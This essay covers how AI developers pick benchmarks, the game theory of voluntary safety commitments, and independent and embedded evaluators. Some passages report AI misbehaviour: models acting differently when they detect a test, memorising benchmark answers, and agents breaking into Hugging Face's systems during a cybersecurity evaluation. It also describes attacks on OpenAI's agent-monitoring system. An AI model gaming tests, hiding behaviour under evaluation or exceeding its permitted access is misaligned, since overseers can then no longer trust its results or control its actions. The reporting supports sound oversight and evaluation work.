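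The experiments are more useful for understanding the role of commitment. A company that announces it will never again report a certain score behaves somewhat like a confederate in the experiments, since other companies can no longer hope to persuade it to resume. Companies also differ from the experiments' participants in being rivals, though some of the language models showed a form of rivalry. Ashery and colleagues found that copies of a model sometimes accepted a loss to reduce their partner's score, although the game rewarded both equally for matching.

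### The rise and fall of two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified was based on SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark that many researchers already knew. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, three engineers per problem, and published 500 of the problems in August 2024. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), SWE-bench Verified became a standard metric in releases of leading models. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, Willison (2026) counted SWE-bench among the benchmarks that "the labs love to list".

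The theory may explain why the cleaned-up version spread so easily. The original benchmark rejected some correct solutions and so understated what models could do. Every developer could expect a higher score on the new version, which kept a familiar name and came from a prominent company. Developers had little to lose by switching. This explanation is an inference from the circumstances, since developers do not usually say why they report a test.

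In February 2026, OpenAI published its reasons for dropping the benchmark. It had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4 per cent). Some tests required details that were not in the problem description, such as a particular function name. If the faulty problems were impossible to solve, a perfect programmer would have scored about 84 per cent on the whole benchmark. The best reported score was already 80.9 per cent.

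OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in the benchmark. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, sometimes word for word. This material was evidently in their training data.

Unlike a keyboard layout, which becomes more useful as more people learn it, a public benchmark can become less useful as more people discuss its test problems online, because those discussions may end up in training data. Developers also learn which tasks matter for the score. Popularity therefore makes scores easier to compare, but over time it makes the comparison less useful. This decline lowers b in the formula. If b falls from 2 to 0.5 while a remains 3, the share needed for a switch falls from 40 to 14 per cent, not counting switching costs.

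The old convention lasted beyond OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic still reported SWE-bench Verified scores for Mythos and Opus 4.7, which it released later. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still has a page of results for it. Dropping a test makes a developer's new models harder to compare with old ones, so keeping it has some value even when its faults are well known.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, and others were using it too. The non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) shows results for it on a public dashboard. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, its staff first checked their setup by reproducing OpenAI's reported GPT-5.4 score. It is hard to know how many users chose the benchmark because of OpenAI's recommendation and how many would have chosen it anyway.

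*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticised the replacement a day after OpenAI recommended it. Someone who had audited the whole benchmark reported there that 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks were unsolvable, and that its maintainers had not replied when told. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped the test before OpenAI did. It had found that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

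OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents and a researcher reviewed them and confirmed 200, while human engineers confirmed 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken.

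The best score had meanwhile risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3 per cent must have passed some of them. This is possible because some faults make a task easier. In 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, the engineers found tests that don't check the whole feature, so an incomplete solution can pass. Copied or memorised solutions could also have helped.

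OpenAI asked others to build new benchmarks instead of naming another successor itself. It wanted experienced developers to write new tasks for these benchmarks rather than take them from existing projects. The company had started the move away from SWE-bench Verified on its own, much as one of three developers could in the calculation above, but it could not guarantee that the next test was good. A committee might have taken longer and examined the replacement more carefully, although OpenAI had already reviewed SWE-bench Verified carefully before releasing it.

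The calculation also assumes that each developer uses either the old test or the new one. In practice, a developer can report both, and the second score takes only some extra computing and staff time. This probably makes lock-in weaker for benchmarks than for keyboards or internet protocols. Reporting both also allows an old test to remain in use long after a better one appears.

### How many tests developers share

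Few benchmarks become as common as SWE-bench Verified did. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examined the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks mentioned, 146 (63.2 per cent) were each used by only one developer, and 89 appeared with only one model.

These figures make the field look more divided than it is, because a specialised test that appears once counts as much as a widely reported one. Developers share a small core of tests, but even the most common, the mathematics test AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8 per cent of the announcements analysed. The tenth most common benchmark appeared in 24.5 per cent and the fifteenth in 16 per cent.

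Baack and colleagues scored each benchmark by multiplying the number of developers that used it by the number of models it appeared with, then taking the square root. They did this to keep developers with many models from dominating the ranking. A test that four developers used for 16 models would rank the same as one that a single developer used for 64. SWE-bench Verified came seventh overall and fourth among closed models, which others cannot download.

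The core also differs between Western and Chinese developers. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, ranked first among Western developers and eighth among Chinese ones. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, ranked sixth in the West and first in China. MMMU, which combines text and images, ranked second in the West and thirtieth in China. This resembles the naming experiments in which players met only a few others and different names survived in different places, but it may have a simpler explanation, such as developers in the two regions making different kinds of model or selling to different customers.

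Developers who use the same test may not agree on what it measures. Only 53.7 per cent of the announcements that mentioned LiveCodeBench presented it as a test of coding, while others listed it under reasoning or work with agents. Developers may also run the same test in different ways, as they did with SWE-bench Verified.

Baack and colleagues also conclude that criticism has little effect on a benchmark's popularity. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29 per cent of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult general test. More than 60 per cent of the announcements that mentioned the test came after this report. This is good evidence that developers did not abandon the test, but they might have used it even more without the criticism. The history of SWE-bench Verified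 suggests that criticism may have more effect when it comes from a large developer that has been reporting its own scores on the benchmark.

The study dates SWE-bench Verified to 2025, although OpenAI released it in August 2024, and therefore wrongly calls it the most widely adopted benchmark of 2025. It also names AIME 2025 as the most frequently mentioned test in one place and GPQA Diamond in another. These errors do not affect the finding that most benchmarks had only one user.

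Developers increasingly report results on tests they created. They had fully or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their models' results, and OpenAI accounted for 10 of these. A company's test can become a focal point if rivals adopt it, and the company can use it for advertising even if they do not.

None of the 231 benchmarks tested safety or bias. Developers usually report such results in model cards, the technical documents that accompany a release, but Baack and colleagues did not include model cards in their study. Companies may therefore test for safety and bias without advertising the results. Their absence from announcements may still weaken the pressure to adopt a common safety test, because customers who read only the announcements would not notice that a company had omitted it.

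## Standards that cost the developer who adopts them

Each company mostly wants to use the same benchmark as the others. But if companies promise to hold back any model that fails a safety test, a company may most want to break that promise when all its rivals are keeping it, because it would then have the market to itself.

How much a company loses by a delay depends on how much it gains by being first. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then affiliated with OpenAI, list some of the advantages of being first in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*: customers who find it hard to switch later, and early access to scarce hardware, data and researchers. Companies that come later also have advantages, because they can learn from the leader's research and know more about the market. The three researchers therefore limit their analysis to cases in which being first has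 at least moderate value.

### Two games

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to adopt a rule under which they delay any model that fails a shared safety test. This table gives the value of each outcome to one of them, and the other faces the same choice:

| | Rival adopts | Rival abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Developer adopts | 4 | 0 |
| Developer abstains | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the chance, in the developer's view, that its rival will adopt the rule. Adopting is worth 4p on average. Abstaining is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Adopting is therefore better when

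4p > 2 + p, which means p > 2/3.

Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. A developer that sees a 60 per cent chance of the other adopting the standard expects 2.4 points from adopting and 2.6 from abstaining, so it abstains. If both developers reason this way, each gets 2 points instead of the 4 each would have got if both had adopted.

If the company that releases first keeps the customers it wins, abstaining while the rival adopts might be worth 5 points instead of 3. Abstaining is then worth 2 + 3p, and adopting would be better only if p were above 2, which a probability cannot be. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which a developer does better by abstaining even if it is certain its rival will adopt. When both abstain, they again get 2 points each.

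Outsiders can't easily tell which game two companies are playing. In both games, a developer gains if its rival adopts the standard, whether or not it does so itself, so it has a reason to say it will adopt the standard even if it won't. A company's statement that it would accept a strict rule if others did is therefore weak evidence that it would.

A reward for adopters can change the decision. A government could provide one by buying AI services only from companies that adopt the rule. If the reward is worth r whatever the rival does, adopting is better in the assurance game when r > 2 − 3p, and in the prisoner's dilemma when r > 2 − p:

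| Chance that the rival adopts | Reward needed in the assurance game | Reward needed in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | More than 2 | More than 2 |
| 50% | More than 0.5 | More than 1.5 |
| 100% | None | More than 1 |

A reward between 1 and 2 turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. With a reward of 1.5, for example, a developer should adopt if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to adopt. A fine of the same size for abstaining would have the same effect on the choice. Either works only if the government can tell who has complied.

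Developers also release models repeatedly, so they can respond to each other. Suppose that, in the prisoner's dilemma, both developers adopt the rule until one breaks it, and neither adopts it again after that. A developer that breaks the rule gains 1 point at once but loses 2 points in every later round. Breaking the rule leaves it worse off on average if the chance of another round is always above one third. If the rival takes an extra round to notice the breach, the chance has to be above 58 per cent. Repetition makes joint adoption possible but doesn't guarantee it, and two developers that start by abstaining may never adopt the rule. Askell and colleagues add that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a single round.

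### Five ways to make adoption more attractive

Askell and colleagues use letters for the payoffs, so that their analysis covers both games. A developer gets a if both adopt, b if it adopts alone, c if it abstains while the other adopts, and d if both abstain. Adopting is better when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Five changes make this more likely:

| Factor | Change in the formula | Something that could bring it about |
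|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | Openness about plans and safety practices |
| Shared upside | a rises | Customers who pay more for safe products |
| Low exposure | b rises | Joint research that solves safety problems |
| Low advantage | c falls | Fines for developers that cut corners |
| Shared downside | d falls | Liability for the harm that unsafe models cause |

In the assurance game above, moving any one of the four payoffs by one point in the right direction lowers the required chance from 67 to 50 per cent. In the prisoner's dilemma, none of these changes is enough on its own, and more trust does not help. Askell and colleagues point out that anything that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the reverse. Building trust is therefore worthwhile only if the companies already prefer joint adoption to being the only one that abstains, or if someone also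 changes the payoffs.

Other industries also reward speed without racing to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues give pharmaceuticals as an example, and think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause. These pressures are weaker in AI because buyers find it hard to judge a model's safety and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. Companies can sometimes regulate themselves, but may need the backing of an outside authority. The US nuclear industry's own inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear scheme and impose sanctions.

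The formula treats adoption as a yes-or-no choice, but real companies can delay a model for a week or a year, and they may disagree about whether a particular delay honours the agreement. Askell and colleagues acknowledge this. It matters for the calculation of repeated rounds, which requires each developer to recognise a breach.

### Small groups and long lists of demands

Two-player games cannot show how the number of participants affects cooperation. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) simulates 100 AI researchers who work in groups of up to 20 and choose whether to follow an ethical norm. Each researcher starts with 1 unit of wealth, and following the norm costs a fraction of it. If too few members of a group follow the norm, there is a chance that everyone in the group loses part of their wealth.

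Strategies spread by imitation. The simulation repeatedly picks two researchers at random, and the first is more likely to copy the second's strategy if it earns more. Some researchers also change strategy at random. Depending on the settings, most of the time nearly everyone ignores the norm, the two strategies coexist, or, rarely, nearly everyone follows it.

Cooperation did better when it required little sacrifice and when people thought failure would bring large losses. In the model, the effect of a possible loss depends only on its probability multiplied by its size, so a 10 per cent chance of losing everything has the same effect as the certain loss of a tenth.

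Smaller groups also helped, because one person's choice is more likely to decide whether the group succeeds. Suppose that half of a group must follow the norm, that each of the other members does so with a probability of 50 per cent, and that failure costs each member 0.5 on average. The model's payoffs then imply these figures:

| Size of group | Chance that one member's choice is decisive | Highest cost worth paying |
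|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 38% | 0.19 |
| 10 | 25% | 0.12 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.09 |

The advantage of cooperating generally falls as groups grow, but LaCroix and Mohseni slightly overstate this when they say it always does. If each of the other members cooperates with a probability of 90 per cent, one member's choice is decisive 10 per cent of the time in a group of two and 18 per cent of the time in a group of three, because a group of three needs two cooperators and a group of two needs only one.

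They conclude that agreements should start in small groups that people join voluntarily, such as individual laboratories or professional bodies. This is a good reason to begin with a few AI developers, but the advice has a serious limitation for them. In the model, a group that fails harms only its own members, whereas a dangerous AI system released by a fourth company could harm everyone, including the three that had agreed to be careful.

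LaCroix and Mohseni also advise against combining many proposals in one agreement, since a signatory has to be willing and able to fulfil all of them. If a developer would accept each of five rules with a probability of 90 per cent, independently, it would accept all five only 59 per cent of the time. They argue for this advice without simulating it, and it does not always hold, because a package can attract developers that want different things from it. If three developers each want a different optional test and vote on the tests one at a time, every test fails, even though adopting all three could leave each developer better off.

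In the model, everyone who promises to follow the norm does so, and there are no rewards or punishments. LaCroix and Mohseni call their conclusions tentative hypotheses that need to be combined with evidence.

### Promises that depend on rivals

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 organisations promised to hold back dangerous models, with no exception for what their rivals might do. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in a database of AI policy documents. They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below them. But each company set its own thresholds and could change its approach if it explained why. The UK government's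 *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published in April, explicitly makes the company's safety requirements conditional on what its competitors do. If another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". The company would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and assess whether it meaningfully increased the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

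The clause reduces the loss from being the only careful company, a factor Askell and colleagues call low exposure. But a single rival can trigger it. If each of ten rivals independently has a 5 per cent chance of releasing such a system in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 40 per cent. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the rival's safeguards are comparable and whether its own adjustment is acceptable.

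Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks, had contained a similar exception for some time. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, write that the original policy, from September 2023, committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. At first, the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers apparently thought the commitment to pause was binding.

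In February 2026, Anthropic dropped that commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but measures such as protection against theft by state-backed hackers became industry recommendations. The company also made some commitments that apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following the recommendations. After four revisions, the July 2026 version of the policy still included an appendix on competitors.

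The companies now start from different places:

| Policy | Starting point | Effect of rivals' conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Hold back a model if its risks stay above the company's threshold | None stated |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Meet the company's own requirements | It may relax them if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Keep a lower, unconditional set of safeguards | It will adopt stronger ones if others do |

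Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and might lower them, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and may raise them. (It would also raise them if it had a clear lead.) The starting point can decide the outcome when two developers each change their rules only if the other does. Both can then remain strict indefinitely if they began strict, or lenient if they began lenient, even if each would gladly tighten its rules once the other did.

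Developers could avoid this by signing an agreement that takes effect only when all of them have signed. In the prisoner's dilemma above, signing would be worth 4 points if the rival signed and 2 if it did not, while refusing would be worth 2 either way, so neither developer would lose by signing. The agreement works only if no signatory can break it secretly or leave whenever it likes, so it depends on checks by outsiders.

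### Whether Anthropic was right to drop its pledge

Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others moved ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund explain that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to announce that a model had reached a threshold, because the announcement would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause.

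Anthropic's argument depends on the belief that the world is safer with Anthropic among the leading developers. Every developer that thinks of itself as the responsible one could make the same argument, and if they all acted on it, none would pause. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge before a rival had forced it to choose.

The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some said that AI companies' safety commitments in general were now worthless. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A real pause would have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously, and might have pushed others to act. Williams and Freund also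 fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

Williams and Freund nevertheless came to see the new policy more favourably than they had at first. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest statement of the policy's limits to a promise the company would not keep. They also value the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic has to explain every 3 to 6 months why it went ahead with its models, and its promise to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguards if the cost is comparable. But the company still largely judges its own work. They argue that it could have made more unconditional promises, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, and that by its own reasoning it should press harder for regulation.

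That last criticism is the strongest, because a law could prevent a careless company from gaining by releasing first. The voluntary frameworks have already contributed to legislation. Eleven other companies followed Anthropic in adopting one, and Williams and Freund say these documents served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the EU. OpenAI has since published a separate framework that explains how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements. A promise that a company later withdraws can therefore have a lasting effect if legislators have copied it.

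### How well companies kept earlier promises

The White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies in 2023, on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how far 16 signatories had kept them. They divided the commitments into 30 indicators and gave each company 1 point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. Two researchers scored each case separately and agreed on 76 per cent of cases, and the whole team settled the rest.

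The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI had the highest, with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, had the lowest, with 13 per cent. Scores differed even more between promises:

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 100% |
| Label or trace AI-generated images and sound | 92% |
| Reward outsiders who report faults | 34% |
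| Protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | 17% |
| Test for all the risks named in the commitments | 13% |
| Share information with governments | 13% |

(The paper also gives 22.9 per cent for protecting model weights, but the individual scores fit the lower figure.)

This pattern is roughly what the two games would predict. Reporting what a model can do also advertises it, whereas security costs money and few customers can see it. But there are other explanations. Companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret, and Wang and colleagues gave no points without public evidence, although most of the commitments did not require companies to publish any. The score for labelling is high partly because half of the companies made no models that produce images or sound and so met most of the requirements automatically.

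The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent. Membership may encourage companies to keep their promises, but the members are also large developers, to which the commitments apply most directly. The scores also do not show whether any company behaved differently because it had signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be more precise, fit each company's business and require it to report what it has done, for example after six months.

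Other researchers score what companies promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates companies' safety policies on a scale from 0 per cent, if a policy does not mention a criterion, to 100 per cent. A moderately detailed treatment gets 50 per cent, and "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". Such ratings make vague language easy to spot, but they measure only the documents, so a company that breaks a firm promise can score higher than one that keeps a cautious one.

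## Independent evaluators

When a developer says it is keeping a burdensome promise, its rivals have little reason to believe it. An independent evaluator can give them better evidence. How much better depends on what the developer lets the evaluator see and publish, and on who pays for the work.

### What an outsider adds

An evaluator can test every company's models the same way. If it runs SWE-bench Verified on all 500 tasks with one harness and the same number of runs, readers no longer have to guess whether a three-point gap between two models comes from the models or the setup.

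Rivals also find an independent evaluator's results easier to believe than a developer's own claims. In the assurance game between two developers, adopting a burdensome rule was worthwhile only if the rival was more than two-thirds likely to adopt it too. Suppose a developer puts that chance at 50 per cent, and the rival then announces that it has adopted the rule. If companies that adopt the rule always announce it, and those that don't still claim to have adopted it 60 per cent of the time, the announcement raises the chance only to 62.5 per cent, which is below two-thirds. If an evaluator confirms every true claim and only 5 per cent of false ones, its confirmation then raises the chance to about 97 per cent.

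An independent evaluator can compare companies' models without revealing one company's secrets to another. Each developer gives the evaluator access to an unreleased model, and the other developers see only the result. The evaluator can also keep its test questions secret from all of them, which makes it harder to train models on the test. But holding several companies' secrets makes the evaluator a target for attackers. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

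### Testing before release

One proposal would apply this to every benchmark score that a company publishes with a new model:

1. At least a week before release, the developer gives the evaluator access to a nearly final version of the model and names the tests it wants.
2. The evaluator runs those tests with a standard setup. If the developer thinks its own harness shows the model at its best, the evaluator runs that too.
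3. The evaluator publishes both results when the model comes out, whether or not the developer likes them.

The second step would settle much of the dispute over harnesses, because a developer could report both a fair comparison and a flattering one. Buyers who plan to use other tools could also use the gap between the two scores to see how much a model's score depends on its developer's harness.

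The procedure has some gaps. A developer that chooses its own tests can leave out the ones it expects to do badly on, so the companies would still have to agree on a minimum list. Someone would also have to check that the released model is the one the evaluator tested, which is difficult. And if the evaluator publishes results only at release, a developer could submit several versions and release the one that scored best, as some companies did on Chatbot Arena. Requiring the evaluator to publish results for every submission would prevent this, but it might reveal unreleased products.

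Under the same proposal, non-profit evaluators would get their money from companies, governments and donors, with no dominant funder and no company representatives on their boards. Until such bodies exist, developers could agree on methods for public benchmarks and publish a joint report that also covers older models. They may have little incentive to do either while vague scores help them all. But once one company accepts outside testing, customers may ask why the others refuse.

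### Crash tests and company accounts

Euro NCAP, a European programme, plays a similar role for cars and has published crash-test ratings since 1997. Carmakers do not have to take part. At first they complained that no car could earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later. Good ratings now help to sell cars, so manufacturers want them. Euro NCAP has made its tests harder over the years and warns readers not to compare ratings from different periods.

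AI models are harder to test from outside. Anyone can buy a car and crash it, but only the developer can provide an unreleased model. A carmaker that designs a car for the crash test usually makes it safer in that kind of crash, whereas a developer that trains a model on the test questions may improve nothing except the score. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test. (Cars can do this too. Volkswagen's diesel engines ran more cleanly when their software recognised an emissions test.)

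Much of the risk from AI may arise before there is a finished model to test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, adds that many risks depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use, as much as on the model.

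Financial auditing is closer to that kind of inspection. Auditors go into a company, look at its records and check its accounts against common rules. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the US created a board in 2002 to oversee the auditors. AI evaluators do not yet have common rules, and no such board inspects their work. The law also requires public companies to be audited, whereas AI developers have mostly invited evaluators in and can stop doing so.

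Auditing is a poor model in one respect, because companies choose and pay their own auditors. In 2000, Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. US law now bars auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, but those companies still pay for the audit.

### Two rivals test each other

Developers can also test each other's models without a third party. Anthropic and OpenAI tried this in June and July 2025 and published their findings that August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's half. Each company ran its internal tests on the other's public models, through the interface that any software developer can use. For the tests, each company switched off some of the safety filters around its own models. The companies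 exchanged results before publication to avoid serious misunderstandings.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, along with its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In the most laborious part, a version of Claude played the user in long simulated conversations based on 250 scenarios and tried to provoke bad behaviour. Another copy of Claude scored about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with clearly harmful requests more readily than Anthropic expected. All the models except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. Overall, o3 and o4-mini seemed at least as well aligned with their developers' intentions as Anthropic's models were.

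That last finding is more believable because it went against Anthropic's commercial interest. But Anthropic designed the tests, and its tools suited some models better than others. It left out OpenAI's o3-pro, which did not work with those tools, and GPT-5, which was not yet available. It also could not use tests that require reading a model's private reasoning. The scores depended heavily on a fairly arbitrary set of scenarios, so Bowman and colleagues call the absolute values meaningless and did not aim for precise comparisons between the companies.

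The exchange also could not show how ChatGPT behaves with its usual instructions and filters, or whether either company had a dangerous model that it had not released. Neither company inspected the other's training or security. A rival is an unlikely choice for that job because it would learn the secrets that a third party is supposed to protect. Two companies that test each other also have a reason to be lenient if each expects the other to do the same.

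### Evaluators inside the companies

The attack on Hugging Face led both companies to promise much deeper access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman followed on 12 September, and promised them "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). (Both companies later signed a White House accord that includes a clause on outside auditors.)

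Under earlier contracts, evaluators had much less freedom. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with evaluators. Evaluators signed non-disclosure agreements and needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. The company said it reviewed their work for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpts do not limit its grounds for refusing approval.

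Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The negotiations had been difficult. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets, according to a Reuters report carried in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

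Anthropic now plans three levels of access. Evaluators on the lowest level study a narrow subject and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is on this level. Evaluators on the middle level get more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public. METR is on the highest level, with similar publication rights and nearly as much access as an employee.

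OpenAI named its assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's agreement can be compared with the one between Anthropic and METR:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether OpenAI would notice |
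| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI approves a list of staff, and assessors can ask to speak to others |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information |

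Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly. When a company withholds information, this at least lets readers see that something is missing. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish something it learned from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

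The other three agreements are narrower. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed a broader study. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement thezvi compares to contract work.

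Critics called this a retreat from Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), published by Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects that OpenAI can often approve the members of the assessors' teams. OpenAI replied that nobody had yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen these relationships.

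The critics are right that evaluators do not see everything an employee can, but limited access can still produce unwelcome findings. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. A more serious gap, as thezvi points out, is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Developers who had agreed on a common rule would want to know whether the others were following it.

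Access also has to last long enough. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, according to Mother Jones, and had so much material to analyse that it relied heavily on AI agents. The team warned that these agents had much worse judgment than human researchers.

Evaluators sometimes have to rely on evidence they cannot publish. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers an Anthropic risk report, explains that METR saw a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages missing from the report's public version. METR tries to mark each conclusion that depends on this material, so that readers know where they have to take its word.

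### The October dismissals

An evaluator working inside a company learns much from its employees, so it matters whether those employees feel free to talk. In early October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, made their case public. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

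In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only orally and without details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". He believed he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he denied it. Wang warned that remaining staff would conclude that they could lose their jobs for working closely with outsiders.

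OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. In a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information. It also referred to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter described, and said it was still committed to outside assessors.

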